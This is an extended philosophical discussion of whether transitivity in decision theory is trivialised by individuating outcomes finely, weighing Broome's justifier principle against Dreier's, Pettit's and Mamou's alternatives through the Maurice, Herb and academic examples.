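Mamou treats these as two separate remedies, and they do look different, since Maurice has three outcomes under the principle and four under the requirement. But Broome says that they come to the same thing, because "a justifier is simply the opposite of a rational requirement of indifference". (Gustafsson uses a related principle to protect his money pumps.)

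Broome seems to be right. Suppose Maurice is indifferent between H_R and H_M and his weak preferences are transitive. If he weakly prefers H_R to some outcome X, he must also weakly prefer H_M to X, because he ranks H_M at least as high as H_R. Similarly, if he weakly prefers X to H_R, he must weakly prefer X to H_M. So he must rank the two evenings the same way against every other outcome, and we would lose nothing by writing H for both.

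Our accusation still depends on whether H_R and H_M are one outcome or two. If they are one, his only fault is the cycle in his preferences. If they are two, he can satisfy transitivity by preferring H_R to H_M, but then that single preference is his fault. He is irrational either way, but a Humean will object more to the second accusation.

### What the limit rules out

Suppose that nothing justifies a preference between H_R and H_M. Maurice prefers H_R to R, R to M, and M to H_M. Then:

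1. Since H_R ≻ R and R ≻ M, transitivity requires H_R ≻ M.
2. Since H_R ≻ M and M ≻ H_M, transitivity requires H_R ≻ H_M.
3. But rationality requires him to have no preference between H_R and H_M.

He can't meet all these demands unless he gives up one of his three original preferences. Saying that he can't rank the two evenings wouldn't help, because transitivity requires him to prefer H_R.

If cowardice is a justifier, the third step no longer applies, and he can rationally hold H_R ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H_M. But a justifier only permits him to prefer H_R to H_M. If he is indifferent between them, he still violates transitivity.

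Herb, the investor, cares only about his return, and a Fiat share pays the same whether he turned down Renault or Volkswagen. So the two Fiat outcomes seem to differ by no justifier, and rationality requires him to be indifferent between them. The same three steps then show that he is irrational. They also apply to the academic with three job offers, who cares only about standing and salary.

This limit restores content to the axioms. When outcomes included the menu, all 24 possible patterns of choice among three options fitted a strict ranking. For the academic, who has no justifiers, only six do, as before.

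If cowardice is the only justifier, ten of Maurice's 24 possible patterns of choice fit a strict ranking. Either choice between H_R and Rome (R) fits, because H_R is on no other menu. There are 12 ways to choose from his other three menus, {R, M}, {H_M, M} and {H_M, R, M}, and five of them fit, which makes two times five, or ten, in all. So transitivity permits Maurice's actual choices but still forbids more than half of the possible patterns.

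### Goodness as the test

For Broome, a justifier must be a difference in how good the outcomes are. Filipović explains that if it really is cowardly to stay at home when one could go mountaineering, Maurice has a justifier, because his two evenings at home are then not equally good.

In *Weighing goods* (1991), Broome takes techniques that economists developed for preferences and applies them to what is good. He accepts that a person's preferences sometimes, but not always, determine what is good for her. In *Ethics out of Economics*, he gives the example of brushing his teeth. He prefers a thorough brushing to a quick one because he thinks it is better for his teeth, but his dentist has hinted that it wears them out. If the dentist is right, Broome prefers what is worse for him.

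The limit depends on this gap between preference and good. If whatever a person preferred were automatically better for her, Herb's preference for one Fiat outcome over the other would make that outcome better for him, and so the preference would justify itself. Anyone else could justify splitting an outcome in two in the same way, and transitivity would be empty again.

A more careful theory says that one thing is better for a person than another if she would prefer it in ideal conditions. Most people who hold this theory count a rational frame of mind among those conditions. But then we would have to know what it is rational to prefer before we could know what is good, and Broome needs to work out what it is rational to prefer from what is good. He thinks this theory is nearer the truth than the simple one but open to many objections of its own.

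Broome also claims that "better than" is transitive as a matter of logic, because "better" is the comparative of "good", as "longer" is of "long". On this view, it is a contradiction to say that A is better than B, B better than C, and C better than A.

If that is right, we have a good reason to use goodness as the test. Suppose that each of Maurice's three original preferences is for the better outcome. Then H_R is better than R, R is better than M, and M is better than H_M, so H_R is better than H_M, and that difference is a justifier. In general, someone who always prefers the better outcome will never need to distinguish outcomes in a way that Broome forbids. If H_R and H_M are equally good, at least one of Maurice's three preferences is not for the better outcome.

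Rachels (1998), in *Counterexamples to the transitivity of better than*, and Larry Temkin argue against the claim about logic. Filipović doubts that the claim is as secure as the law of non-contradiction, and also doubts that a truth of logic about goodness could impose requirements on anyone's preferences.

His doubt about preferences seems more serious. A smoker can prefer another cigarette while agreeing that it would be worse for her, without contradicting herself. Broome therefore needs a further claim to get from the logic of "better than" to a requirement on her preferences. That claim might be that a rational person prefers whatever she believes to be better, which is plausible but isn't a truth of logic.

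### Does the test assume its own answer?

According to Buchak's (2009) review of his book *Decision Theory and Rationality*, José Luis Bermúdez objects that the principle is circular. To use it to assess someone, we must already know whether it is rational to prefer one of two outcomes to the other. A theory of rational preference is supposed to settle that, so we would need a complete theory before we could apply the principle meant to complete it. Bermúdez concludes that the principle could help us explain and predict what people do, but not judge whether they are rational.

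The charge of circularity has a fairly good reply in Maurice's case. To find out whether his preferences among home, Rome and the mountains are rational, we ask whether an evening at home without cowardice (H_R) is better than one with it (H_M). We can answer that without a view about Rome or about cycles. The circle would be vicious only if our sole reason for thinking H_R better than H_M were that his original preferences seemed reasonable.

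Filipović argues that other cases are less clear. In his variant of the Maurice example, Maurice would feel silly watching the documentary about mountains. Filipović thinks we can't say whether that feeling makes the evening worse in the relevant way until we have decided whether Maurice may rationally distinguish evenings by how he feels about rejected alternatives, which is the question we were trying to answer. In another example, Broome refuses to split an outcome when a new alternative only brings different considerations to mind and leaves the outcome as good as it was. Filipović suspects Broome would say the same about the documentary, but he isn't at all sure, and he treats this uncertainty as part of the problem.

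Broome's account of what is good for a person suggests an answer, though probably not the one Filipović expects. In *Ethics out of Economics* he counts anything worth having as good for a person, including mere fun, and says that her tastes help to determine what is good for her. If kayaking thrills someone more than mountain climbing does, kayaking may be better for her. By that standard, an evening spent feeling silly is worse for Maurice than the same evening without the feeling. But the feeling is part of the evening only if he would really have it in front of the television. If the silliness occurs to him only while he is comparing his options, it is one of those considerations that come to mind without changing how good the outcome is.

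Filipović then asks why Herb's hatred shouldn't count if Maurice's silliness does. He thinks that Broome would need a list of rationally allowed feelings.

Suppose Herb would be miserable whenever he looked at his Fiat shares and remembered turning down Volkswagen, but happy with them if he had turned down Renault. Then the two outcomes would differ in how good they were for him. He would be unusual, and he would no longer care only about his return, but his preferences would make sense. In Filipović's story, Herb hates the *idea* of the investment, which sounds more like a feeling about the choice than something he would have to live with afterwards, and if so, it isn't a justifier.

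This makes the limit easier to meet than it first appears, because people with strong enough feelings about what they turned down will usually meet it. Transitivity still isn't empty, since most people don't have such feelings about most things and can't acquire them at will.

Bermúdez also worries that a theory built on goodness itself can't guide people's decisions, because they know what is good only through their own beliefs about it. Buchak is more willing to accept that a theory could assess people by standards they couldn't have used while deciding. Such a theory would be enough for Broome, whose purpose here is to judge whether a set of preferences is rational.

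### Reasons that played no part

James Dreier objects that Broome's principle may excuse someone because of a reason she never had. Another Maurice might have the same three preferences but never have thought about cowardice. Staying at home would be just as cowardly for him, so there is a justifier, and the principle counts H_R and H_M as different outcomes. But as Dreier writes, in a passage that Baccelli and Mongin quote, "the apparent violation might not be a result of any such unusual preference", and in that case it might be a real violation.

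Broome can reply that a justifier alone doesn't make anyone's preferences rational. Transitivity also requires the careless Maurice to prefer H_R to H_M, and if cowardice means nothing to him, he presumably doesn't. So he violates transitivity even on the finer description. This agrees with Dreier's verdict, which Mamou quotes, that Maurice is irrational if he hadn't noticed the cycle, or had noticed it but didn't care about the relation between the alternatives.

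A harder case for Broome is someone who does prefer H_R to H_M but prefers mountaineering to home because of something else, such as habit. His preferences are all consistent with each other, and Broome's principle gives no ground for criticising them. Whether this is a flaw in the principle depends on whether rationality concerns only which preferences people have or also why they have them. Decision theorists mostly study which preferences people have, so they may not mind that the principle allows his.

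Baccelli and Mongin take Dreier's objection to be more damaging than that. Like Dreier, they would rather individuate outcomes by the agent's actual preferences, but they keep a smaller role for justifiers. When investigating what the agent thinks is impractical or unnecessary, we can charitably assume that she has the obvious reason, as with the woman who turned down tea when her host also offered cocaine.

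### Two meanings of "rational"

Baccelli and Mongin also complain that the word "rational" in Broome's principle is ambiguous. In a *thin* sense, a person is rational if her preferences are coherent, given whatever desires and beliefs she has. In a *thick* sense, her desires and beliefs must themselves be justifiable.

Baccelli and Mongin illustrate the thin and thick senses of rationality with the guest who takes the second-largest piece of cake. To show that she is rational in the thin sense, we only have to check that her choices are consistent if she wants to be polite. The thick sense requires us to ask whether politeness was appropriate in the circumstances, and perhaps even what justifies politeness as a social institution. Since most decision theorists work with the thin sense, Baccelli and Mongin propose to reword the principle. Roughly, a difference between two outcomes would count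 if we could postulate a preference between them and conclude that the agent's choice was rational given that preference.

But reworded like this, the principle would exclude nothing. We can postulate that Herb prefers "Fiat rather than Renault" to "Fiat rather than Volkswagen", and given that preference his choices are perfectly coherent. We could do the same for anyone, because with unlimited redescription there is always some set of preferences that makes the choices coherent. (This may be another reason to look at the agent's actual preferences instead, as Baccelli and Mongin recommend.)

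So if Broome's limit is to rule anything out, "rational" has to have its thick sense, which is also how Bermúdez reads him. Broome has little reason to resist this reading, since he is arguing that consistency isn't enough. He also doesn't have to answer every question that the thick sense raises. To assess the cake guest, we need to know whether taking the largest piece would have been rude, but we don't have to justify manners themselves.

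### Norms other than rationality

Richard Bradley rejects the principle for a different reason, according to Baccelli and Mongin. He thinks norms can settle which preferences should determine our list of outcomes without being requirements of *rationality*. For example, it might be foolish or petty of Herb to care which shares he turned down without being irrational. Buchak similarly suggests that people who set up their decision problems badly may have some fault other than the kind of irrationality that decision theorists study.

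Broome's own later work makes this objection harder to dismiss. In *Practical reason*, he separates rationality from normativity, which concerns what people ought to do or have reason to do. His main argument for the distinction, summarised in *John Broome* (2023), an annotated list of his publications, is that whether someone is rational depends only on what is in her mind, but whether she does what she ought to do also depends on the world outside it. The examples of rational requirements at the start of his *Reasoning with preferences?* (2006) all concern how a person's attitudes fit together. For instance, she must not have contradictory beliefs or intend something she believes to be impossible.

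The 1991 principle is hard to reconcile with the view that rationality depends only on the mind. Imagine two Maurices with the same thoughts and feelings. One turns down an ordinary climb, and the other turns down a climb that, unknown to him, would have killed anyone who tried it. Suppose that only the first is in fact being a coward. Then only he has a justifier, so he is rational and the other is not. But if rationality depends only on the mind, they must be equally rational. Filipović notices a similar consequence of any limit that doesn't come from the agent's own interests. Two people could have the same preferences for the same reasons, yet one could be rational and the other irrational because their contexts differed.

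Broome could repair the principle by letting the agent's beliefs supply the facts. Both Maurices believe that staying at home would be cowardly, and if they were right, it would be worse than staying at home without cowardice, so both would have a justifier. But the standards for which facts make an outcome better or worse would still have to come from outside the agent. Otherwise, Herb would have a justifier as long as he believed that turning down Volkswagen makes a Fiat share less worth having.

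Broome could also concede Bradley's point and drop the word "rational". Outcomes would then be different if and only if they differed in a way that justified a preference, by whatever norm was relevant. Transitivity would be the only requirement of *rationality* in the theory, and we would use ethics to decide which outcomes count as different. A moderate Humean might like being able to call Herb's preference between the two Fiat outcomes misguided without calling it irrational. But she would still be relying on an ethical judgement about which differences matter when she said his preferences were cyclic, and that isn't very Humean.

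### What the limit costs

Suppose someone prefers choosing a Fiat after turning down a Renault to choosing a Fiat after turning down a Volkswagen, although nothing justifies this preference. Her other preferences are ordinary and contain no cycle. Nobody could offer her a choice between these two outcomes, and the preference need never affect what she does, but she is still irrational under a rational requirement of indifference.

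A Humean has to deny this, and others may also find it harsh. Mamou reports that Dreier thinks Broome's limit makes rationality too constraining.

Filipović raises a practical side of the objection. If Maurice's feeling of silliness doesn't count as a justifier, being rational means giving up something he values, and it is unclear what he gets in return. Broome can answer that if the feeling makes Maurice's evening worse, it is a justifier, and if it doesn't, he has lost nothing worth having. This answer is reasonable, but it will persuade Maurice only if he accepts Broome's view of what is worth having.

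### Would a few requirements be enough?

The drawback would be smaller if a few undisputed requirements of indifference were enough. The safest candidate is a rule Bermúdez considers, which forbids counting two descriptions of the same state of affairs as different outcomes.

Buchak illustrates the problem with an experiment in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that threatened 600 lives. Most preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving all 600. But when the certain option was described as 400 lives lost and the gamble as a one-third chance that nobody would be lost, most preferred the gamble. The options were the same under both descriptions, but the majority preference reversed.

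Even a Humean could accept a rule against this, at least for people who realise that the descriptions match, because it only forbids them to prefer something to itself. But the rule doesn't forbid Herb's preferences. Turning down Renault and turning down Volkswagen are different events, so his two Fiat outcomes are different states of affairs, not one state described in two ways.

We could require the agent to be indifferent between outcomes that differ only in what she turned down, provided that this does not affect how she feels afterwards. That would cover the academic. It would also block the proof that any choices fit a transitive ranking, because the proof distinguishes outcomes only by the menu they were chosen from. The requirement seems sensible, but it is already a general judgement about what is worth caring about, and a Humean would have to reject it.

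A list of narrower requirements would catch few cycles, because splitting any one of the three outcomes in a cycle is enough to remove it. Suppose that rationality required the academic to treat the full professorship (A) as one outcome and the associate professorship (B) as one outcome, whatever she turned down, but allowed her to distinguish two versions of the assistant professorship. Then her preferences could be

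C_A ≻ A ≻ B ≻ C_B

and there would be no cycle. To convict her, the list would have to cover all three jobs.

Whether a few requirements are enough depends on what we want from them. If the list covered just three sums of money, say $20, $50 and $100, transitivity would no longer be empty, because it would rule out a cycle among those sums. But people could still have cyclic preferences among jobs, holidays or shares without being irrational, so the axiom would rule out much less than economists want.

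Even with so short a list, the Humean would have to call some single preferences irrational, such as a preference for getting $100 after turning down $50 over getting $100 after turning down $20. This concession is small, and her view would otherwise stay close to the moderate one, but she could no longer claim that only combinations of preferences can be irrational.

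## Limits set by the agent's own attitudes

Someone who finds Broome's limit too demanding can use the agent's own attitudes to decide which differences between outcomes count. We would then only have to find out what she cares about, without having to say what she is allowed to care about.

Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, sets Broome's principle beside two rules of this kind, which she takes from Dreier and another philosopher, Philip Pettit:

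| Rule | Two outcomes are different if and only if | Maurice may split "staying at home" if |
|---|---|---|
| Broome | they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them | it is rational for him to care what he turned down |
| Dreier | the agent actually prefers one of them | he does care what he turned down |
| Pettit | they differ in a property that the agent desires or wants to avoid | turning down the mountains gives his evening a property he cares about |

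Buchak calls Broome's rule *externalist* and Dreier's and Pettit's rules *internalist*, because theirs depend entirely on the agent's state of mind. That makes them easier for a Humean to accept, but applying them requires knowing more about the agent. A theorist who wants to assess her needs access to her non-practical preferences or similar facts about her psychology. An agent who wants to guide her own choices has to learn these facts by introspection.

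### Asking Maurice what he prefers

In *Rational preference*, Dreier (1996) hopes decision theory can serve as a theory of practical rationality, and he finds Humeanism very attractive. So he needs a limit that doesn't condemn any single preference. As Mamou reports it, we ask Maurice whether he prefers mountaineering to home because he cares about how the one choice relates to the other. If he does, we may split staying at home into H_R and H_M, and his preferences over the finer outcomes must be transitive. If he doesn't, home is one outcome and his preferences are cyclic.

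Maurice's finer ranking is transitive only if he also prefers H_R to both M and H_M. These preferences are non-practical, so he has to use his imagination to find out whether he has them.

Filipović explains how Maurice could do this for H_R and M. Maurice pictures staying at home as it would be if Rome were the only alternative, and then compares that evening with mountaineering. In effect, he asks himself which he would like more if staying at home were not cowardly. Dreier argues at length that such preferences make sense and that people can know them fairly reliably, and Filipović grants both points. He adds that Savage's theory already includes something similar, because it ranks "constant acts", which lead to the same outcome whatever happens. Hardly any real act is like that. A constant picnic, for example, would have to be exactly as pleasant in a thunderstorm as in sunshine, but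 we can still say whether we would like one.

This seems easy enough when we can picture the difference, such as an evening of self-reproach. It is stranger when the outcomes differ only in what the agent turned down. If we ask the academic to imagine taking the full professorship instead of the associate one, and then instead of the assistant one, she will imagine the same job twice and presumably say she is indifferent. We wanted to know whether she has a preference, so her answer is not a failure of introspection. Because she is indifferent, Dreier's rule counts her professorship as one outcome, which makes her preferences cyclic.

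If Maurice hates being a coward, he will probably pass. He prefers staying at home without cowardice (H_R) both to staying at home with it (H_M) and to going climbing. If cowardice means nothing to him, he is indifferent between H_R and H_M, so he fails for the same reason as the academic.

But caring about the difference isn't enough for him to pass. Suppose Maurice does mind being a coward, but would prefer mountaineering to staying at home even if nobody could call him one. Then he prefers M to H_R, and his preferences run

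H_R ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H_R

This is a cycle that doesn't involve H_M, so splitting the outcome has not helped him. Dreier's test correctly counts him as irrational.

In the passage that Mamou quotes, Dreier gives a Maurice who has never noticed that his preferences go in a circle as an example of someone who doesn't care about the relation between the alternatives. That seems too quick, because Maurice might choose the mountains because he can't bear to be a coward, without ever having compared his three preferences. If so, he should pass, since the test concerns what he cares about, not how much he has reflected on it. He fails only if he finds, when we point out the cycle, that cowardice had nothing to do with his choice.

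Dreier's question to Maurice is also stricter than the rule in Buchak's list, because it is about why he prefers the mountains. The man who prefers H_R to H_M but goes mountaineering out of habit has a preference between the two evenings, so the rule allows him to count them as different. But he has to answer "no" to Dreier's question, which gives a ground for criticising him that Broome's limit did not. The drawback is that rationality then depends on people's reasons as well as their preferences.

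### Does Maurice have these preferences at all?

The test assumes there is a fact about which non-practical preferences someone has. Buchak notes that some people think it is up to the agent which of H_R and H_M she prefers, while others think the decision theorist may fill in the answer. If theorists may fill it in however they like, and may also distinguish outcomes as finely as they like, they can always describe an agent as consistent. So Dreier has to say that this preference is up to the agent.

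Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, gives a reason to doubt that agents have many preferences of this kind. In everyday life, we explain people's behaviour by citing attitudes with coarse objects, such as a desire to drink some coffee. The preferences in decision theory have much finer objects, such as drinking coffee in the morning when one isn't running late and there is enough left for one's flatmate. Thoma argues that it is often implausible to ascribe such fine attitudes to people, even when they choose intentionally and for reasons. Maurice may therefore have had no view about H_R and M until we asked him, in which case asking him created the preference we were trying to uncover.

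Dreier could accept this and say he is testing the preferences Maurice would form if he thought about it. The test would then be vaguer but not useless, since the academic would presumably still be indifferent after thinking about it.

Thoma's own recommendation would be more damaging. She thinks we should treat preferences in decision theory as redescriptions of what people choose or would choose. Nobody would then have a preference between H_R and H_M for Dreier to test. But her argument is about how best to *explain* choices, and someone judging whether a person is rational could reasonably use a different idea of preference.

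### Mauricette and Alanis

Mamou agrees with Dreier that Broome's limit is too strict, but gives two counterexamples to Dreier's alternative. He takes the crucial question to be whether Maurice prefers H_R to M, and argues that this preference is neither necessary nor sufficient for someone in Maurice's position to be rational.

Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers home to Rome because she is very sensitive to a historical rivalry between Italy and her own country, and being in Italy when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Nothing in her story suggests that she prefers H_R to M. She seems to like skiing more than being at home, whatever the alternative. So she fails the test, although her preferences make as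 much sense as Maurice's.

Alanis is like Mauricette, except that she prefers H_R to M. The relief at having escaped homesickness in Rome is worth more to her than a day on the slopes. She passes the test, but Mamou thinks she passes for the wrong reason. Her choices form a cycle because of how she feels about Rome when she could have stayed at home, and her preference for H_R over M isn't what justifies them.

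Mauricette is a good counterexample to a test that looks only at H_R and M. But the rule in Buchak's list applies to any pair of outcomes, and the outcome to split in Mauricette's case is Rome. Let R_H be visiting Rome having turned down home, and R_M visiting Rome having turned down mountaineering. Only R_H makes her homesick, so she prefers R_M to R_H, and her preferences are

R_M ≻ M ≻ H ≻ R_H

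This is transitive as long as she has the further preferences it requires, such as preferring a visit to Rome without homesickness to an evening at home. She presumably does, given how much she loves the city.

Alanis needs both splits, since she also cares whether she turned down Rome when she stays at home. One ranking that fits everything Mamou tells us about her is

R_M ≻ H_R ≻ M ≻ H_M ≻ R_H

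Alanis passes when we test all her outcomes, and that seems to be the right result. Only someone who passes the test and is irrational could show that it isn't sufficient, and Alanis isn't irrational. Her case shows only that her preference for H_R over M doesn't explain why she is rational.

The one preference that Mamou takes Dreier to be looking for isn't sufficient. Suppose Maurice prefers H_R to M and M to H_M, but says he is indifferent between H_R and H_M. He has that preference and still violates transitivity, so we have to look at the whole set of preferences.

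Mamou foresees this amendment and objects that it asks too much of the agent. If Maurice has to examine every comparison of this kind before he can claim to be rational, the experimenter has shifted the burden of proof onto him. The number of comparisons does grow quickly. With three options, each split according to which of the others it was chosen over, there are six outcomes and 15 pairs of them, 12 of which nobody could face as a choice. With ten options there are 90 outcomes and 4,005 pairs, only 45 of which anyone could face as a choice.

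But this doesn't seem to be a serious problem. Transitivity applies to just as many pairs when someone ranks 90 ordinary dishes, yet she can order without going through all 4,005 comparisons. It is a condition her preferences have to meet, not a procedure she has to carry out. We can also avoid most of the work by splitting an option only if it matters to her what she turned down, since for most options it won't.

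Mamou also rightly objects that even the amended test doesn't explain why people have these odd preferences or what they are choosing between. He would rather treat non-practical preferences as evidence that someone is rational, and look for the justification in what she thinks her options are.

### Desires for properties

Pettit's rule offers an explanation of this kind. Pettit (1991), in *Decision theory and folk psychology*, begins by asking how far decision theory captures what moves people to act. According to Mamou's summary, Pettit objects that the theory deals only with attitudes to prospects, such as eating a small apple or eating an orange, when people are really motivated by the *properties* of those prospects. Suppose John wants to go to the cinema tonight, but his mother hoped to spend the evening with him and would be disappointed. Going to the cinema has one property that attracts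 John and another that puts him off, and his ranking of that prospect doesn't reveal the conflict.

Decision theory takes someone's attitudes to outcomes as given, and it has no rule for when two outcomes are the same. Pettit concludes that the theory isn't autonomous, because it needs an outside principle for identifying outcomes. He thinks this principle comes from folk psychology, the ordinary practice of explaining what people do by what they want and believe. The guest who chooses between pieces of fruit is an example. She could take a big apple and leave her host either an orange or a small apple. To decide whether these are the same outcome, we have to know that she doesn't want to be greedy, and we learn this in the way we usually learn what people want.

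Mamou agrees that decision theory is incomplete, but finds no explicit argument that *folk psychology* has to complete it. He thinks an idealised theory of how to represent decisions could complete it instead. He may be right about the general rules, but to apply them to a particular guest, we would still have to find out what she wants. Filipović leaves Pettit's view aside because Pettit himself thinks it makes decision theory neither autonomous nor practical, so it is an unlikely basis for a theory of how people ought to choose. But we could still use Pettit's rule without accepting his other conclusions.

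Thoma's argument gives Pettit some support, although she is discussing a different question. If ordinary explanations mention coarse attitudes, the natural explanation of Maurice's choice is that he doesn't want to be a coward. He need not have compared H_R with H_M. He dislikes cowardice, and only H_M involves it, so he can work out that he prefers H_R. This is a much easier way to know a non-practical preference than imagining an impossible choice.

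In practice Pettit's rule and Dreier's will usually agree, but they can differ in two ways. Suppose that staying at home instead of going mountaineering makes Maurice feel like a coward but also grateful to be safe, and that the two feelings exactly cancel out. He is then indifferent between H_R and H_M, so they are one outcome under Dreier's rule, but they are two under Pettit's because they differ in properties he cares about. He is irrational under either rule, because transitivity requires him to rank H_R and H_M the same way against everything else if he is indifferent between them, and he doesn't.

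The rules also differ when someone prefers one outcome to another without liking or disliking any property of either. Dreier's rule allows him to count them as two outcomes, but Pettit's doesn't. There are probably no such people, though. If "chosen over Volkswagen" counts as a property, anyone who prefers one Fiat outcome to the other can say this is the property he wants to avoid. Pettit's rule is stricter than Dreier's only if it excludes properties like that, and it is hard to see how it could do so while still leaving the matter to the agent.

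One advantage of desires for properties is that we can check them against other choices. If Maurice really dislikes cowardice, we can expect him also to dislike staying at home after refusing a parachute jump. If he cheerfully refuses the jump, and nothing else explains the difference, we have a reason to doubt his story about the mountains. With Dreier's test, we learn only that he ranks H_R above H_M, and we can't predict from this how he would feel about refusing the jump. But a Humean can't require Maurice's dislikes to be general, since she would then be calling some desires irrational because of what they are for.

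### Assuming that the description is complete

Mamou argues that anyone who applies decision theory to a problem already assumes that its description includes everything relevant to the agent. He proposes this instead of a rule for splitting outcomes. For example, a textbook problem might offer a choice between bets on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn, with only sums of money as outcomes. Anyone who applies the theory to it assumes that the agent doesn't also enjoy looking at balls of a particular colour. If the agent did, the outcomes would have to include that.

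He gives two arguments for this *relevance claim*. First, if we couldn't trust the description, it would be pointless to act on advice that relied on it. Second, if descriptions weren't meant to be complete, someone whose preferences looked inconsistent could always blame the description instead of her reasoning.

Maurice's problem can be described with the outcomes H, R and M, or with H_R, H_M, R and M. The two descriptions can't both contain exactly what matters to him. He is irrational if the three-outcome description is complete, but not if he needs the four-outcome one. Mamou says that when we move from one to the other we are assessing "a different Maurice, in a different decision problem". Decision theory doesn't determine which Maurice is the real one. Mamou thinks that question belongs to a separate theory of representation, which would settle how to describe a problem before we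 apply the axioms.

He concludes that Broome's argument rests on a category mistake. Moderate Humeanism is a view about which preferences are consistent under a given description. It neither allows nor forbids redescription, so it can't be faulted for allowing too much of it.

This division of labour has some appeal. Someone who says both that the bank is open and that the bank is not open contradicts herself only if she means the same bank each time. Logic alone can't settle whether she does, so we ask her, but we don't think logic is empty for that reason. In the same way, once we have fixed a description, transitivity excludes most patterns of choice. It becomes empty only if we may change the description whenever it is convenient.

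According to Buchak, Bermúdez instead counts assessing how well someone has set up her decision problem as part of the normative use of decision theory. Mamou separates this assessment from decision theory because otherwise we could not tell whether someone had reasoned badly about the right problem or reasoned well about the wrong one. That is a good reason to assess the setup and the reasoning separately, but it doesn't show that the two assessments belong to different theories.

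Mamou allows that the axioms can show that a description includes too much. If the room is equally warm whichever colour of ball comes out of the urn, the temperature can't affect the decision, even if the agent likes to be warm, so the description can omit it. But the axioms can't show that a description has left out something she cares about.

He also considers whether the problem would disappear in Richard Jeffrey's version of expected utility theory, where preferences rank propositions. The desirability of a proposition there is an average of the desirabilities of the different ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. Let D stand for desirability, and let q be the probability that Maurice would be a coward if he stayed at home. Then

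D(H) = (1 − q) × D(H_R) + q × D(H_M)

So the coarse outcome H falls between the two finer ones. An objector could say that a rational Maurice will therefore make the same choices whichever description he uses, and that it no longer matters which is right.

Some invented numbers show why this doesn't work. Let D(H_R) = 10, D(R) = 7, D(M) = 4 and D(H_M) = 2. If Maurice doesn't know what he would be turning down and sets q at a half, then D(H) = 6, and he ranks Rome above home and home above mountaineering, without a cycle. But when he chooses, he knows the alternative. If it is Rome, then q = 0 and D(H) = 10, so he stays at home. If it is mountaineering, then q = 1 and D(H) = 2, so he goes mountaineering. His choices form the old cycle, although the four desirabilities haven't changed.

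The objector might insist that Maurice take the words "staying at home" at face value, whether or not staying would make him a coward. Mamou replies that this requirement is about understanding an offer, not about rationality. That seems right, since it would be odd to call Maurice irrational for remembering which option he was about to turn down.

The main weakness in Mamou's proposal is that nobody has yet supplied the theory of representation. He admits that an argument against Humeanism might succeed at that earlier stage, and claims only that Broome hasn't refuted Humeanism with decision theory. Filipović thinks the missing theory faces a dilemma. If whatever agents find relevant counts as relevant, they will hardly ever count as irrational. But if the theory departs from their judgments, it supplies all the constraints itself, and the assumption that descriptions are complete adds nothing.

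Roberto Fumagalli published another reply to the charge of trivialisation in 2020, covering both descriptive and normative uses of decision theory. Filipović finds that what it says about normative theory differs little from what Broome or Mamou had said. If that is right, Fumagalli's reply faces either the objections to Broome's limit or the dilemma just described.

### Herb passes every test

Filipović's main objection applies to any limit that depends only on the agent's attitudes. Herb, the investor, really hates the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen. He prefers "Fiat rather than Renault" to "Fiat rather than Volkswagen", so he satisfies Dreier's rule. His other non-practical preferences plausibly fit too, and we could add any that were missing to the story. He also satisfies Pettit's rule if being chosen over Volkswagen is a property he wants to avoid. A description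 that didn't mention what he turned down would leave out something relevant to him, so Mamou has no reason to prefer that coarser description.

Filipović thinks the trouble comes from a "double evaluation". The agent evaluates outcomes according to her interests, and under an internal limit she also uses those interests to decide what counts as an outcome. If she puts A in two places in her ranking, she has some reason for doing so, and for that reason she sees A as two outcomes, one ranked higher than the other. So it will be very hard for anyone to violate the axioms.

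This overstates how easy it is to pass, because someone can have a reason for ranking A differently in two comparisons without seeing any difference in A. The academic's reasons are about how the jobs compare in standing and salary, and they don't give the full professorship a property in one comparison that it lacks in the other. Similarly, a cup with one lump of sugar tastes the same to the coffee drinker whether she turned down two lumps or three, and if she doesn't mind which she turned down, the cup is the same outcome in both cases.

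So internal limits still exclude some of the most familiar cycles, in which small differences add up to a large one. They permit cycles that arise because someone cares about what she turned down. Many people would want to distinguish the academic from Maurice in roughly this way, but the same distinction groups Herb with Maurice, which is a problem.

### Odd but not inconsistent

A moderate Humean can reply that this is where Herb belongs. His feelings are bizarre, but they don't conflict. If we describe his purchases as finely as he does, they fall into three groups. He likes the idea of buying Fiat rather than Renault. He hates the idea of buying Fiat rather than Volkswagen, or Volkswagen rather than Renault. We can suppose that he has no strong feelings about the other three purchases: Renault rather than Fiat, Renault rather than Volkswagen, and Volkswagen rather than Fiat. In each of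 his three choices he takes something from a better group than the alternative, so his preferences among these purchases aren't circular.

His preferences can still go wrong. Suppose all three shares are on offer, and he hates buying Fiat whenever he could have had Volkswagen, and Volkswagen whenever he could have had Renault. If those feelings outweigh his liking for Fiat over Renault, he has to buy Renault, and buying Volkswagen instead would go against his own ranking.

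Herb passes the tests only if he cares about something besides money, enough to give up some of his return to avoid buying Fiat instead of Volkswagen. Filipović introduces him as an investor whose *only* objective is a higher return, which on a strict reading is incompatible with hating a purchase because of what it replaced. If return is all he cares about, his two Fiat outcomes are the same to him, and he is as irrational as the academic.

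Buchak's comparison with belief helps the Humean. We can ask whether someone's beliefs are consistent with one another, and separately whether they are reasonable given her evidence. Someone with an elaborate conspiracy theory may have consistent but unreasonable beliefs. Similarly, Buchak thinks we can ask whether someone's preferences are consistent, and separately whether her desires track what would really satisfy her, or what is good. Herb's preferences may be consistent but unreasonable. A strict Humean won't call them unreasonable either, but she already accepts that it isn't irrational to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, so she can easily tolerate a hatred of buying a Fiat instead of a Volkswagen.

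Filipović would reply that his worry is about cycles of practical preferences in general, not about Herb in particular. For *any* such cycle, an agent could have non-practical preferences that make it consistent, so the theory never rules out a cycle as such. Adding preferences that no one can act on doesn't make the preferences people do act on any less circular. In a passage that Filipović quotes, Dreier answers that a theory has practical significance when "it provides a criterion for the rationality of preferences and actions", and that whether a preference is rational depends on what else the agent prefers.

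Both are partly right. Filipović is right that under an internal limit we can't call choices irrational by looking at them alone, so Broome's conclusion about practical preferences survives. But an extreme Humean would say that nobody's preferences are irrational, and under Dreier's rule the academic's are. They would remain so unless she changed one of them or really came to care which job she had turned down. Transitivity therefore constrains her. Whether a person meets the requirement depends on her attitudes, so two people who make the same choices can differ in whether they meet it. Moderate Humeans should find this acceptable, since they already think that rationality depends on how a person's attitudes fit together.

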